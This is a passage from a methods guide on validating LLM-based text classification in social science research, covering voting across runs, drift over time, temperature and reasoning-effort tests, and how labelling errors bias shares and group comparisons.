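A researcher who has several labels for each text can use the most frequent one, or the mean if the labels are numerical scores. Fang and colleagues recommend this as a simple way to smooth out random variation. If a text has two possible labels and each run is right with probability p, the chance that a majority vote of three runs is right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Chance that one run is right | Three votes | Five votes | 25 votes |
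|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 78 percent | 84 percent | 98 percent |
| 60 percent | 65 percent | 68 percent | 85 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 35 percent | 32 percent | 15 percent |

Voting across runs reduces random errors on texts the model usually labels correctly. When the error is systematic and the model usually mislabels a text, as with the hospital budget stories in the earlier example, voting makes the wrong label more likely.

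The overall gain from majority voting is often small. Suppose each run is right 70 percent of the time on 30 of the 50 unstable newspaper articles and 40 percent of the time on the other 20. One run gets about 29 of the 50 right, and a vote of five runs gets about 31.5. Voting therefore raises accuracy on all 500 articles by about half a percentage point and costs five times as much.

Palacios and colleagues saw no gain when they took a majority vote over three runs of their two-model method. The separate runs had F1 scores between 0.902 and 0.906, while the vote scored 0.899. The runs tended to remove the same harmless details, so the vote kept those errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* explains more generally that methods for combining human ratings may not work for LLMs whose errors are correlated.

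Combining different models can make the errors less alike, but it also adds the weaker models' mistakes. Compared with Sonnet alone, a vote among Sonnet and two other models raised recall on the same notes from 0.981 to 0.986 but lowered precision from 0.844 to 0.832 and F1 from 0.907 to 0.902.

Researchers who take a majority vote across runs also need a rule for ties. With three categories, five votes can split two, two and one. Always choosing the more serious category would inflate its total, so choosing randomly between the tied categories is safer. If researchers will use voted labels for the full collection, they should also calculate the validation score from voted labels, because a single run's score measures a different procedure.

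### Using unstable texts as a queue for human review

Texts whose labels change between runs are natural candidates for people to check. How efficient this is depends on how much more often the classifier mislabels these texts than texts with unanimous labels. The researcher can compare the two error rates on the reference sample.

| Five runs on 500 articles | Articles | Majority label wrong | Error rate |
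|---|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 455 | 38 | 8 percent |
| At least one differs | 45 | 22 | 49 percent |

In this invented example, correctly relabeling the 45 unstable articles by hand fixes 22 of the 60 errors and raises accuracy from 88 to 92.4 percent. A random selection of 45 articles would contain only five or six errors. The remaining 38 errors are in articles that looked stable, so a person should also check a random sample of those.

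Relins and Birks ran a similar test on the police logs. They sorted the segments into three groups by their five votes, and a reviewer checked 250 segments for all four problems, making 1,000 judgements.

| Result of the five runs | Judgements | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 638 | 99 percent |
| Strong evidence | 146 | 87 percent |
| Uncertain | 216 | 24 percent |

The uncertain group was clearly the best place to look for errors. But it also included segments that received "weak" in all five runs, so the 24 percent reflects weak evidence as well as instability. The only reviewer knew the model's answer.

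Some labels with stable votes were still seriously wrong. The reviewer accepted only 16 of the 34 "strong" labels for substance misuse. Across runs, the model tended to treat a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem and to confuse alcohol with illegal drugs. Even with the five runs combined, the model found each of the four problems more often than the reviewer did. Relins and Birks conclude that nobody should rely on the labels for decisions about individual cases.

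A text whose label changes between runs may also have no clearly correct label. Nakamura and colleagues ran models ten times at temperature 1 on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the labels changed more often on texts that had divided the human coders. When such a text comes up for review, one person's label may settle very little, and it may be more useful to ask whether the codebook needs another rule. To find texts that could prompt new rules, Nakamura and colleagues suggest looking for disagreement between different models, which can also expose errors that one model makes in every run.

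Asking the model how confident it is could avoid the need for extra runs. Reiter and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often its label matched the label from another run, and with how often it matched the human majority label. The average gap was 7 to 10 percentage points for another run of the same model and 11 to 16 points for the human majority label, so stated confidence was a better guide to the model's consistency than to its agreement with people. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

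Tichý and colleagues found that confidence identified the problematic items in some runs but not in others, where the model was overconfident throughout. Researchers who use confidence to build the queue should test it on the reference sample, as they do instability.

### Changes over months

Five runs in one afternoon measure how much the labels vary over a few hours, not over weeks or months. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how models and an expert divide Sumerian myths into segments, treats these as two different kinds of reliability. Each model ran ten times in fresh sessions, with almost no time between runs, while the expert repeated the work after intervals of five weeks to ten months.

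A company can change a model without changing its name. Palacios and colleagues used models through Amazon's Bedrock service, where this can happen, so they say their results apply to the models Bedrock provided between 30 May and 28 June 2026. Companies also retire models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

A good log lets a researcher compare a later run with the original. Drawing on the advice of Fang and colleagues and of Reiter and colleagues, it should contain:

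- the provider, the model's name and its exact version
- the full prompt, including any examples, and the number of texts in each request
- the temperature, seed, output limit and other settings
- the date and time of each request
- the raw output and the label read from it
- the code that sent the requests and read the answers

Fang and colleagues recommend logging every version of the prompt, since even small revisions can change the labels. They suggest keeping the scripts and logs under version control and archiving a copy with a service such as Zenodo. Logs can contain personal or copyrighted text, which the researcher may have to remove before publishing the logs.

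Keeping a copy of an open model offers more protection than any log, because the researcher can preserve the model file, the form of compression and the software version, and run the same model years later. But a large model needs expensive hardware and some technical skill to run.

With a commercial model, researchers can rerun the reference sample regularly to check whether the model has changed. Suppose that the original five runs agreed with one another on 96 percent of the 500 articles, so about 20 labels differed. Six months later, a new run under the same model name agrees with each of them on only 90 percent, so about 50 labels differ. Ordinary run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the drop, and the researcher should suspect that the company has changed the model or the way it runs.

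The researcher should then score the new run against the reference labels. Even if macro F1 is unchanged or higher, the errors may have moved to another category, so the researcher should compare precision and recall for each category. If the company announces that it will retire a model, the researcher should run the replacement on the reference sample while the old model is still available. It is best not to label the first half of an archive with one model and the second half with another, because the switch could look like a change in news coverage.

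A new model, prompt or output format always requires a new validation, and so does a clear drop in agreement with the old runs. The existing human labels are enough for this, provided that the codebook is the same and nobody has used the test set to revise the prompt. If the project adds another newspaper or another year of coverage, even an unchanged model may do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Checking this requires people to label a fresh sample of those articles.

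## Testing sensitivity to temperature

Once a researcher knows how much the labels vary at one temperature, they can repeat the runs at other temperatures to see whether the validation score depends on temperature. But in 2026 several companies stopped letting users change the temperature of their newest models, so researchers cannot run this test on them.

### Designing the test

A reasonable test of the newspaper classifier uses temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with five runs at each. For 500 articles, that comes to 10,000 requests. The articles, prompt, model version and all other settings, including top-p, stay the same.

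The runs should cycle through the four temperatures, with one run at each per round. If all the runs at 0 took place on Monday and all the runs at 1.5 on Friday, a change in the company's service during the week would look like an effect of temperature.

The researcher then reports macro F1, agreement between runs and the share of invalid outputs separately, as in this invented example:

| Temperature | Macro F1, invalid outputs counted as misses | Macro F1, valid outputs only | Agreement between runs, valid outputs | Invalid outputs |
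|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 99 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 97 percent | 0 percent |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 95 percent | 0 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.772 | 0.798 | 91 percent | 6 percent |

At a temperature of 1.5, most of the fall in macro F1 comes from unreadable outputs, which a stricter output format might prevent. The differences between the other three rows are too small to matter. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.005 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.003, so a gap of 0.004 could easily be chance.

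A researcher who plans to use these results to choose a temperature should run the comparison on the development set. Picking the best of four temperatures on the test set inflates the final score, just as picking the best of four prompts does.

Temperatures are hard to compare between models. Many models accept values up to 2, but the Claude models that have a temperature setting only accept values up to 1. The same temperature can also change more labels in one model than in another, because the gaps between the labels' scores differ.

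### Why one run per temperature is not enough

If a model writes its label without reasoning first, temperature should have only a small effect on accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 500 articles are borderline. At temperature 1, the model gives the more probable label for each a probability of 0.6, and that label is correct for 30 of the 50. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the more probable label and gets 30 right. At temperature 1, it gets 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 26 right on average, so accuracy on all 500 articles falls by 0.8 percentage points.

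But the number of correct articles in a single run at temperature 1 has a standard deviation of about 3.5, nearly as large as the expected loss of four. In roughly one run in six, the model would get at least 30 of the borderline articles right, and the researcher would see no loss. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 articles.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 100 times at each of five temperatures, enough to show how misleading single runs can be. In each run, the model judged 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station against nine quality criteria, such as being complete and unambiguous, which gave 117 yes/no judgements. Three evaluators had agreed on the reference labels. F1 here is the score for finding a defect, not macro F1.

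| Temperature | Median F1 | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.48 |

With a standard deviation of 0.07, the F1 scores of two runs at the same temperature differ by about 0.08 on average, more than the largest gap between the medians. A researcher with one run at each temperature could have found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 more than doubled F1 or cut it by more than half.

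Shefa and colleagues conclude that temperature had little influence and that its effect had no consistent direction. However, the dip at 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent, because the gap between the medians at 0.3 and 0.5 is roughly four times its standard error. There is also no obvious reason why 0.5 should be worse than both 0.3 and 0.7. A change in the service between one group of runs and the next could have caused the dip.

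### Scores change little between 0 and 1

Other experiments also found only small changes in scores over this range. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, tested models on two tasks that normally require experts. One was to classify how innovative the updates to software applications were, and the other was to find original suggestions in product reviews. They took F1 from the first of three runs and the consistency rate from all three. These are GPT-4.1's results for the updates:

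| Temperature | Macro F1, first run | Same label in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | 97.0 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 98.0 percent |
| 1 | 0.636 | 97.9 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.650 | 96.8 percent |

Nowak and colleagues report that performance declined slightly at higher temperatures across their models. For GPT-4.1, the score fell by about two points and then mostly recovered at a temperature of 1.5. At each temperature, 2 to 3 percent of the texts changed label across the three runs. If some of those texts were in rare categories, ordinary run-to-run variation could explain the whole pattern.

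Tichý and colleagues repeated their runs at up to six temperatures between 0 and 2, using three models and the 115 examples of the word "like". GLM-5.1's accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent as temperature rose from 0 to 1, a difference of two or three examples. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, running as a reasoning model, improved modestly over the same range and reached a median accuracy of 82.6 percent and a macro F1 of 81.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores declined slightly and then stayed roughly stable.

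Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks, most worth one or two marks. They measured the model's average error against human markers as a share of the available marks.

| What the model received | Average error at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8 |
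|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.185 to 0.197 |
| Also the correct solution | 0.110 to 0.112 |
| Also a deliberately wrong solution | 0.358 to 0.369 |

Temperature changed the error by at most 0.012. Adding the correct solution to the prompt reduced it by more than 0.07, and adding a wrong one raised it by more than 0.16. Improving the codebook in the prompt is therefore likely to be a better use of time than tuning the temperature.

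### Repeatability depends on the model and the task

The experiments differ much more in how temperature affected agreement between runs. GPT-4.1's consistency rate, the share of items that got the same label in all three runs, hardly changed. But Mistral Large's fell sharply in both of Nowak and colleagues' studies, from 97.3 percent at temperature 0 to 82.8 percent at 1.5 on the software updates, and from 91.1 to 61.1 percent on the product reviews. The Claude models also became noticeably less consistent.

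Tichý and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same labels in every run at temperatures 0 and 0.5 (a kappa of 1 between runs) and still had a kappa of 0.88 at temperature 2. However, its labels matched the reference less well than those of the other models they tested. GLM-5.1's kappa between runs was 0.89 to 0.92 at temperatures up to 1 and fell to 0.74 at 1.5.

DeepSeek-V4 Pro's kappa was only about 0.77 to 0.80 at every temperature from 0 to 1, so setting the temperature to 0 did not make its labels noticeably more repeatable. A likely reason is that it reasons before answering, which gives numerical noise more chances to change the label.

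The task can affect the repeatability of marks more than the temperature does. In Yeadon and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, 89 to 93 percent of the physics answers received the same mark in all five runs, and most of the others varied by a single mark. At 0.4 and 0.8, 91 to 97 percent received the same mark every time. Extra randomness should not make marks more repeatable, so the small difference probably has another cause, such as varying load on the servers.

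The same model also marked 60 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, six times at temperature 0. No script received the same total all six times. The totals for a script had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some varied by as much as 15. Two companies hosted the model, but the marks from each ranked the essays almost identically, so differences between the hosts do not explain the instability. Marks for short physics answers were far more repeatable at temperature 0.8 than essay marks were at temperature 0.

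Raising the temperature can also show which categories are unstable. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, GPT-4o labelled descriptions of distorted thinking five times at temperature 0.5 and five times at 0.7, choosing at most two labels per text. Average Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.52. It fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 for "no distortion", but from 0.40 to 0.16 for "mental filter", which means focusing only on the negative. Such a result would give a researcher good reason to rewrite the definition of that category.

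### Invalid outputs at high temperatures

At temperatures above 1, some models fail to produce readable labels. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's maximum temperature was 1.5, and both of its runs at that setting failed entirely. GLM-5.1 failed on 28 of 345 responses at 1.5, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed only once at 2. Tichý and colleagues attribute most of the failures to responses that weren't valid JSON, the structured format the prompt required. Nowak and colleagues excluded temperature 2 from their results because the outputs were so often unreadable.

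Failures like these can distort measured agreement. GLM-5.1's 28 failures are 8 percent of its responses. If failures counted as a separate label and fell on random examples, they alone would lower a kappa of 0.90 to about 0.73. That is close to the 0.74 in the results, so the model's readable labels may have been almost as repeatable at 1.5 as at 1. Computing agreement with and without the failures would show whether they were.

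### The argument over low temperatures

Nowak and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0.5 or lower for work that needs a strict output format or high reproducibility, unless there is a conceptual reason to go higher. Yeadon and colleagues used 0 for their main experiments to reduce random variation. Another advantage of 0 is that a model that does not reason before answering always outputs the most probable label, which is the label that a majority vote over many runs at a higher temperature would normally pick.

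The argument against a temperature of 0 is that it makes agreement between runs uninformative. Ten runs on a borderline article would normally all return the same label, and the output would not show how close the decision was. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* argues that agreement at 0 would be "trivially consistent". It used 0.5 and 0.7 instead, because it treats a label that stays the same despite some randomness as a sign that the text strongly supports that label.

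This argument is sound for models that write the label directly, although temperature 0 is less deterministic than it assumes, as the results for the physics essays show. The result also depends on the temperature chosen, which is a harder problem. A final label had to appear in at least four of the five runs. At a temperature of 0.5, 407 of the 2,530 texts had no such label from GPT-4o under at least one of the two prompts. At 0.7, the number rose to 642. The researchers picked these temperatures by trial and error, so the number of texts counted as ambiguous depends partly on that choice.

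A researcher can label the full collection at a low temperature and run the reference sample a few more times at temperature 1 to see how uncertain the model is. Temperature 1 suits this because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But the validation score has to come from the setting that will produce the final labels.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, no longer lets users adjust the temperature. A request that sets temperature, top-p or a similar setting to anything but the default returns an error, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The rule also applies to later Opus models, including Opus 5, and to Claude Sonnet 5. According to the guide, a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

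Other companies restrict the setting in different ways. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature from their requests unless reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons, is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Developers also have to remove the options that return token probabilities, so researchers cannot use those probabilities to find borderline texts.

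Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the service ignores custom temperatures but returns an error for some other unsupported settings. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls temperature deprecated and advises developers to remove it.

| Model | Custom temperature | Reasoning effort levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Returns an error | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6 Astra | Must be removed | No "none" level |
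| GPT-6.1 Sol | Must be removed | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with effort "none" | Include "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Not given on the model's page |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Deprecated | low, medium, high |

The rules on setting temperature vary even among one company's models and can change with a new release, so researchers should check the documentation for the exact model they plan to use. The restrictions also make it harder to compare models under identical settings. Shefa and colleagues compared ten models at a temperature of 0.7 where possible and at the default otherwise.

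### Detecting an ignored setting

A service that silently ignores the temperature setting is more dangerous than one that returns an error, because the researcher may not realise that the test cannot go ahead. If a researcher set Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, every run would use the default temperature of 1. The researcher could find almost the same scores and agreement each time and wrongly report that the classifier is robust to temperature. A paper that gave the temperature as 0 would also be wrong.

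The same thing can happen when requests pass through another company, such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one service. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that temperature is "silently ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5 and that the request still succeeds. Sending the setting directly to Anthropic would return an error.

A researcher can test the temperature setting with a prompt that has many possible answers, such as a request for the opening sentence of a short story. The researcher sends it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at the highest value allowed, with caching off. If the setting works and the model does not reason first, the answers at 0 should begin almost identically, as they did in Horace He's test, and the answers at the highest value should differ. If the answers vary just as much at both temperatures, the service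 is probably not applying the setting.

It is harder to check whether the temperature setting is reaching a reasoning model, because the model's answers may vary at every temperature. Invalid outputs can be a sign that it is. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's kappa was flat from temperature 0 to 1, but the model failed completely at 1.5, which suggests that the setting was reaching it. A lack of invalid outputs doesn't show that the setting is being ignored, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced almost none at temperature 2 even though its agreement between runs fell.

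Shefa and colleagues' results show why such a check is worthwhile. F1 varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 1, which would also happen if the setting were ignored. They chose GPT-5.4 because it supported different temperatures, but they used it through OpenRouter, and their methods section doesn't describe any test that the setting took effect. F1 may still have varied this much even if the temperature was actually 0, because the model had to list and explain the defects it found, and one changed token in such a long answer could affect many later judgements.

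### What to test instead

If the temperature is fixed, the researcher can still run the classifier several times at the default to measure the variation that will affect the final labels. The methods section should state that the temperature was not adjustable and give the default if the company publishes it.

The main setting left to vary is reasoning effort. It can be tested in the same way as temperature, with several runs at each level, in alternating order, on the same texts. The researcher should also record the cost, since higher effort usually uses more tokens. Reasoning effort may well affect accuracy more than temperature does, because it changes how the model arrives at the label.

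There is little evidence on this for text classification. The closest comes from the physics questions, where Yeadon and colleagues compared direct answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 with two forms of reasoning. In one, they prompted the same model to reason step by step. In the other, they gave the original prompt to DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons without being instructed to.

| What the model received | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning model |
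|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.103 |
| Also the correct solution | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.125 |
| Also a wrong solution | 0.369 | 0.253 | 0.391 |

The figures are again average errors as a share of the available marks. Both forms of reasoning cut the error by over 40 percent when the model had no solution to consult. But when it had one, right or wrong, the reasoning model did slightly worse than the model that answered directly. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the longer reasoning may have made the model rely even more on the supplied solution. A codebook is also reference material that the model must apply, so the highest effort level may not give the best labels. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiment compared different prompts and models rather than effort levels of one model.

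Effort levels have their own pitfalls:

- The same name can stand for different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises users to test the levels again.
- Defaults differ. Opus 5 reasons unless the user turns it off, while Opus 4.8 did not reason unless asked. A researcher who changes only the model's name therefore changes two things at once.
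- A service may replace an unsupported level. OpenRouter turns "xhigh" into "high" for models without an "xhigh" level, so a test of both would run the same setting twice.
- Reasoning counts towards the output limit on Claude models. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of tokens before it writes a label. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens at the two highest levels.

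Researchers can still run a full temperature test on open-weight models, either on their own computers or through a hosting service that applies the temperature setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also allow a full test, but only with reasoning turned off. The results hold only for the model tested. Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 reacted so differently to the same temperatures that results from one would have poorly predicted results from the other.

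If an open-weight model writes a one-token label without reasoning, a single run may be enough. The researcher saves the probability of each label at temperature 1. To find the probabilities at another temperature T, they raise each one to the power 1/T and divide each result by the sum of the results. For an article with probabilities of 0.88 for economy and 0.12 for health, a temperature of 2 gives √0.88 = 0.94 and √0.12 = 0.35, and dividing by their sum gives 0.73 and 0.27. By repeating this for all 500 articles, the researcher can predict how often two runs would agree at any temperature. They can measure invalid outputs only by running the model.

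## How classification errors affect the findings drawn from the labels

Researchers usually use labels to calculate a share, such as how much of the archive concerns security, or to make a comparison, such as whether one newspaper covers security more than another. Either result can be wrong even when F1 is good, because F1 reflects how many errors the model makes, while the result also depends on how those errors are distributed across the texts.

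### Errors in a share

People labeled 50 of the 500 newspaper articles (10.0 percent) as security, and the model labeled 39 (7.8 percent). The model missed 22 security articles and wrongly included 11 others, so its count was 11 too low. The model's count divided by the human count always equals recall divided by precision, here 0.560/0.718 = 0.78. In Pangakis and Wolken's tests of GPT-4, recall exceeded precision in 20 of the 27 tasks, so the model overcounted the category in those tasks.

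Labelling more articles with the model does not remove the gap. A share of 7.8 percent from 500 articles has a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.2 percent, which includes the human figure. If the model labels 100,000 articles with the same error rates, the interval narrows to 7.6 to 8.0 percent, but the estimate is still wrong.

F1 depends on the sum of the misses and the false positives, while the error in a share depends on the difference between them. Three classifiers with the same F1 for security can therefore give quite different shares:

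| Security articles found | Missed | Wrongly added | F1 | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 22 | 11 | 0.63 | 7.8 percent |
| 31 | 19 | 18 | 0.63 | 9.8 percent |
| 34 | 16 | 24 | 0.63 | 11.6 percent |

The second classifier makes more errors than the first (37 versus 33), but its errors almost cancel out in the total. It would suit a study that needs only the total, but would be no better than the first for choosing articles to read.

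Errors that cancel at one share may not cancel at another. Suppose security coverage doubled from 10 to 20 percent of the archive and the first classifier kept its recall of 0.56 and its false positive rate of 0.024. The share it labeled as security coverage would rise from 7.8 to 13.2 percent, an increase of 5.4 points instead of the real 10. Constant error rates shrink differences but do not reverse them as long as recall is higher than the false positive rate.

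### Errors that depend on what the study compares

Classification errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose the archive contains 50,000 articles from each of two newspapers, the North and the South, and the North covers security more often. Two models each label all the articles. The table gives counts per 1,000 articles.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
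| Security articles, according to people | 120 | 100 |
| Model X: found | 96 | 80 |
| Model X: wrongly added | 22 | 22 |
| **Model X: total** | **118** | **102** |
| Model Y: found | 84 | 92 |
| Model Y: wrongly added | 22 | 22 |
| **Model Y: total** | **106** | **114** |

Across both newspapers, models X and Y each have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80. But model X's labels correctly show more security coverage in the North than in the South, while model Y's show the reverse. Model Y misses 30 percent of the North's security articles and only 8 percent of the South's, perhaps because the North reports security mainly through court cases. With so many articles, model Y's false result would be highly statistically significant (p < 0.001).

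When an LLM's labels are the outcome variable in a regression, the estimates are unbiased only if the labeling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). Because LLMs make different errors, the choice of LLM can change the result.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. This is an exaggeration for a single share, because mislabeling 5 percent of texts can change the share by at most 5 percentage points. But the difference between two equally large groups could be wrong by up to 10 points, which is enough to reverse the 2-point difference between the newspapers.

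The usual reference sample is too small to reliably compare precision and recall between newspapers. If the sample contained 25 security articles from each newspaper, model Y might correctly label 18 in the North and 23 in the South. Even if the true recalls were equal, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time.

### How often the labels lead to a wrong conclusion

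Baumann and colleagues measured the problem in their 2025 paper *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They used five to seven reasonable prompts for each task and always set the temperature to 0.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half the groupings were based on information such as the author's party or gender, and the rest on whether a text contained a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels and compared the conclusions at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

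| Error | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| Type II | Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32 percent | 59 percent |
| Type S | Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4 percent | 16 percent |
| Overall risk | Type I averaged with the sum of the other two | 31 percent | 50 percent |

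A fourth type of error, Type M, is an error in the size of a difference. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 41 percent on average.

These figures describe researchers who pick a model and prompt without looking at the results. A dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and prompt and report the one with the most convenient result. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the difference for 68 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed one. Some of these combinations used tiny models that few researchers would choose, but the seven best models alone could produce a false difference in 70 percent of cases.

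A higher F1 was only loosely associated with a lower risk. The risk typically exceeded 40 percent when F1 was below 0.5, but one task included combinations with an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50 percent. Baumann and colleagues used weighted F1, and macro F1 might have better reflected errors in rare categories. But for several models and tasks, the conclusions were also worse than random errors would have produced at the same F1. This suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared, as with the two newspapers.

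Agreement between human labellers was not significantly related to the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the labels. The p-value was a better warning sign, since conclusions were least reliable when it was close to 0.05.

That last result also shows a weakness of the measure. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Labels from a second human team would also sometimes move the p-value across the threshold, and the study doesn't show how often. The models are also old, and newer ones probably do better, so the 31 percent is a poor forecast for a current model. The examples that combine a high F1 with a high risk don't depend on how good the average model is.

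Yang (2025) describes similar instability in a project that relabelled the data from 14 political science papers with 15 models. The new labels gave highly variable estimates and often changed the original conclusions.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, took up Baumann and colleagues' warning about the freedom to choose a model and prompt. They compared six open-weight models on four political science tasks under identical conditions. They measured agreement with human labels and did not test hypotheses, so their study supports only part of the argument. A different model was best on each task:

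| Task | Best model by macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|
| How far speakers in EU Council debates approve of a proposal | Llama 3.1 |
| Whether climate impacts in speeches seem near or distant | Qwen 3 |
| Tone of news about the US economy | DeepSeek R1 |
| Policy topic of speeches in New Zealand's parliament | GPT-OSS |

Telling the model to act as an expert or to reason step by step sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse. A researcher could therefore justify any of several setups in advance, and the choice might change the findings.

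### Prompt and model choice compared with reruns

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how much labels depend on the wording of a prompt. They ran the original prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. They then had another program paraphrase the prompt more and more freely, labelled the texts with each version and calculated alpha again.

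With GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, alpha between identical runs was above 0.8 for most of the 12 tasks. It generally fell as the prompt's wording moved further from the original. Some of the loosest paraphrases were garbled, so a drop in alpha for those is weak evidence about the classifier. On several tasks, though, agreement fell quickly even with mild rewording. Barrie and colleagues do not set a general cutoff, but they advise researchers to inspect any paraphrase that scores below 0.8. If the paraphrase still means the same as the original prompt, the classification is fragile.

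Nakamura and colleagues provide data for a more direct comparison. They created 64 versions of a prompt by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as the definition and the classification rules, and ran seven open-weight models on texts from 14 studies. Their ten reruns at temperature 1, described earlier, used the same models and texts but a single prompt.

The two results are on different scales, but both can be converted to the share of texts on which two labels differ. For reruns, the published figures give only an upper limit of that share, calculated by assuming that the labels for every unstable text split five to five.

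| Model | Two prompts differ, texts on which people agreed | Two prompts differ, texts that divided people | Two reruns differ, texts on which people agreed | Two reruns differ, texts that divided people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 6–7 percent | 13–16 percent | at most 0.5 percent | at most 1 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4 percent | 11–14 percent | at most 0.6 percent | at most 3 percent |
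| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8–11 percent | 18–24 percent | at most 7 percent | at most 17 percent |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 4–6 percent | 17–18 percent | at most 6 percent | at most 23 percent |

For Gemma and Qwen, changing the prompt altered several times as many labels as rerunning the same prompt. Changing the prompt also had more effect for Llama, but the difference may be small. For GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, the figures do not show which mattered more. Removing the classification rules is a bigger change than rewording them, so rewording might alter fewer labels than these figures suggest. Of the prompt's six parts, the rules improved agreement with people the most.

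This fits Reiter and colleagues' finding that changing the task design widened the interval around a share far more than reruns did. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also had little effect on most scores. Consistent results from five runs of one prompt are therefore weak evidence that a finding is robust, and the money for reruns would usually be better spent on a second prompt or model.

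Changes to the instructions also affect how people label. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Model* (2025) found that new label names or formats changed the labels given by both people and models, while typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. Some sensitivity to wording therefore comes from the category itself and would also affect a study labelled by hand.

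The choice of model can also make findings harder to replicate. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that results vary significantly between models and between versions of the same model. It recommends open-weight models, which other researchers can rerun.

Baumann and colleagues recommend preventing selective reporting by choosing the models, prompts and settings before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. A stricter option is to register the full analysis in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried before registering. These measures limit researchers' freedom to choose a result, but they do not remove a bias that all the chosen models share.

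### Correcting the estimate with the human sample

The reference sample can do more than produce a score, because it shows how far the model's share is from the human one. Suppose the model puts 8.0 percent of the full archive under security. In the random sample of 500, its share was 2.2 points too low, so the researcher adds the gap:

corrected share = 8.0 + (10.0 − 7.8) = 10.2 percent

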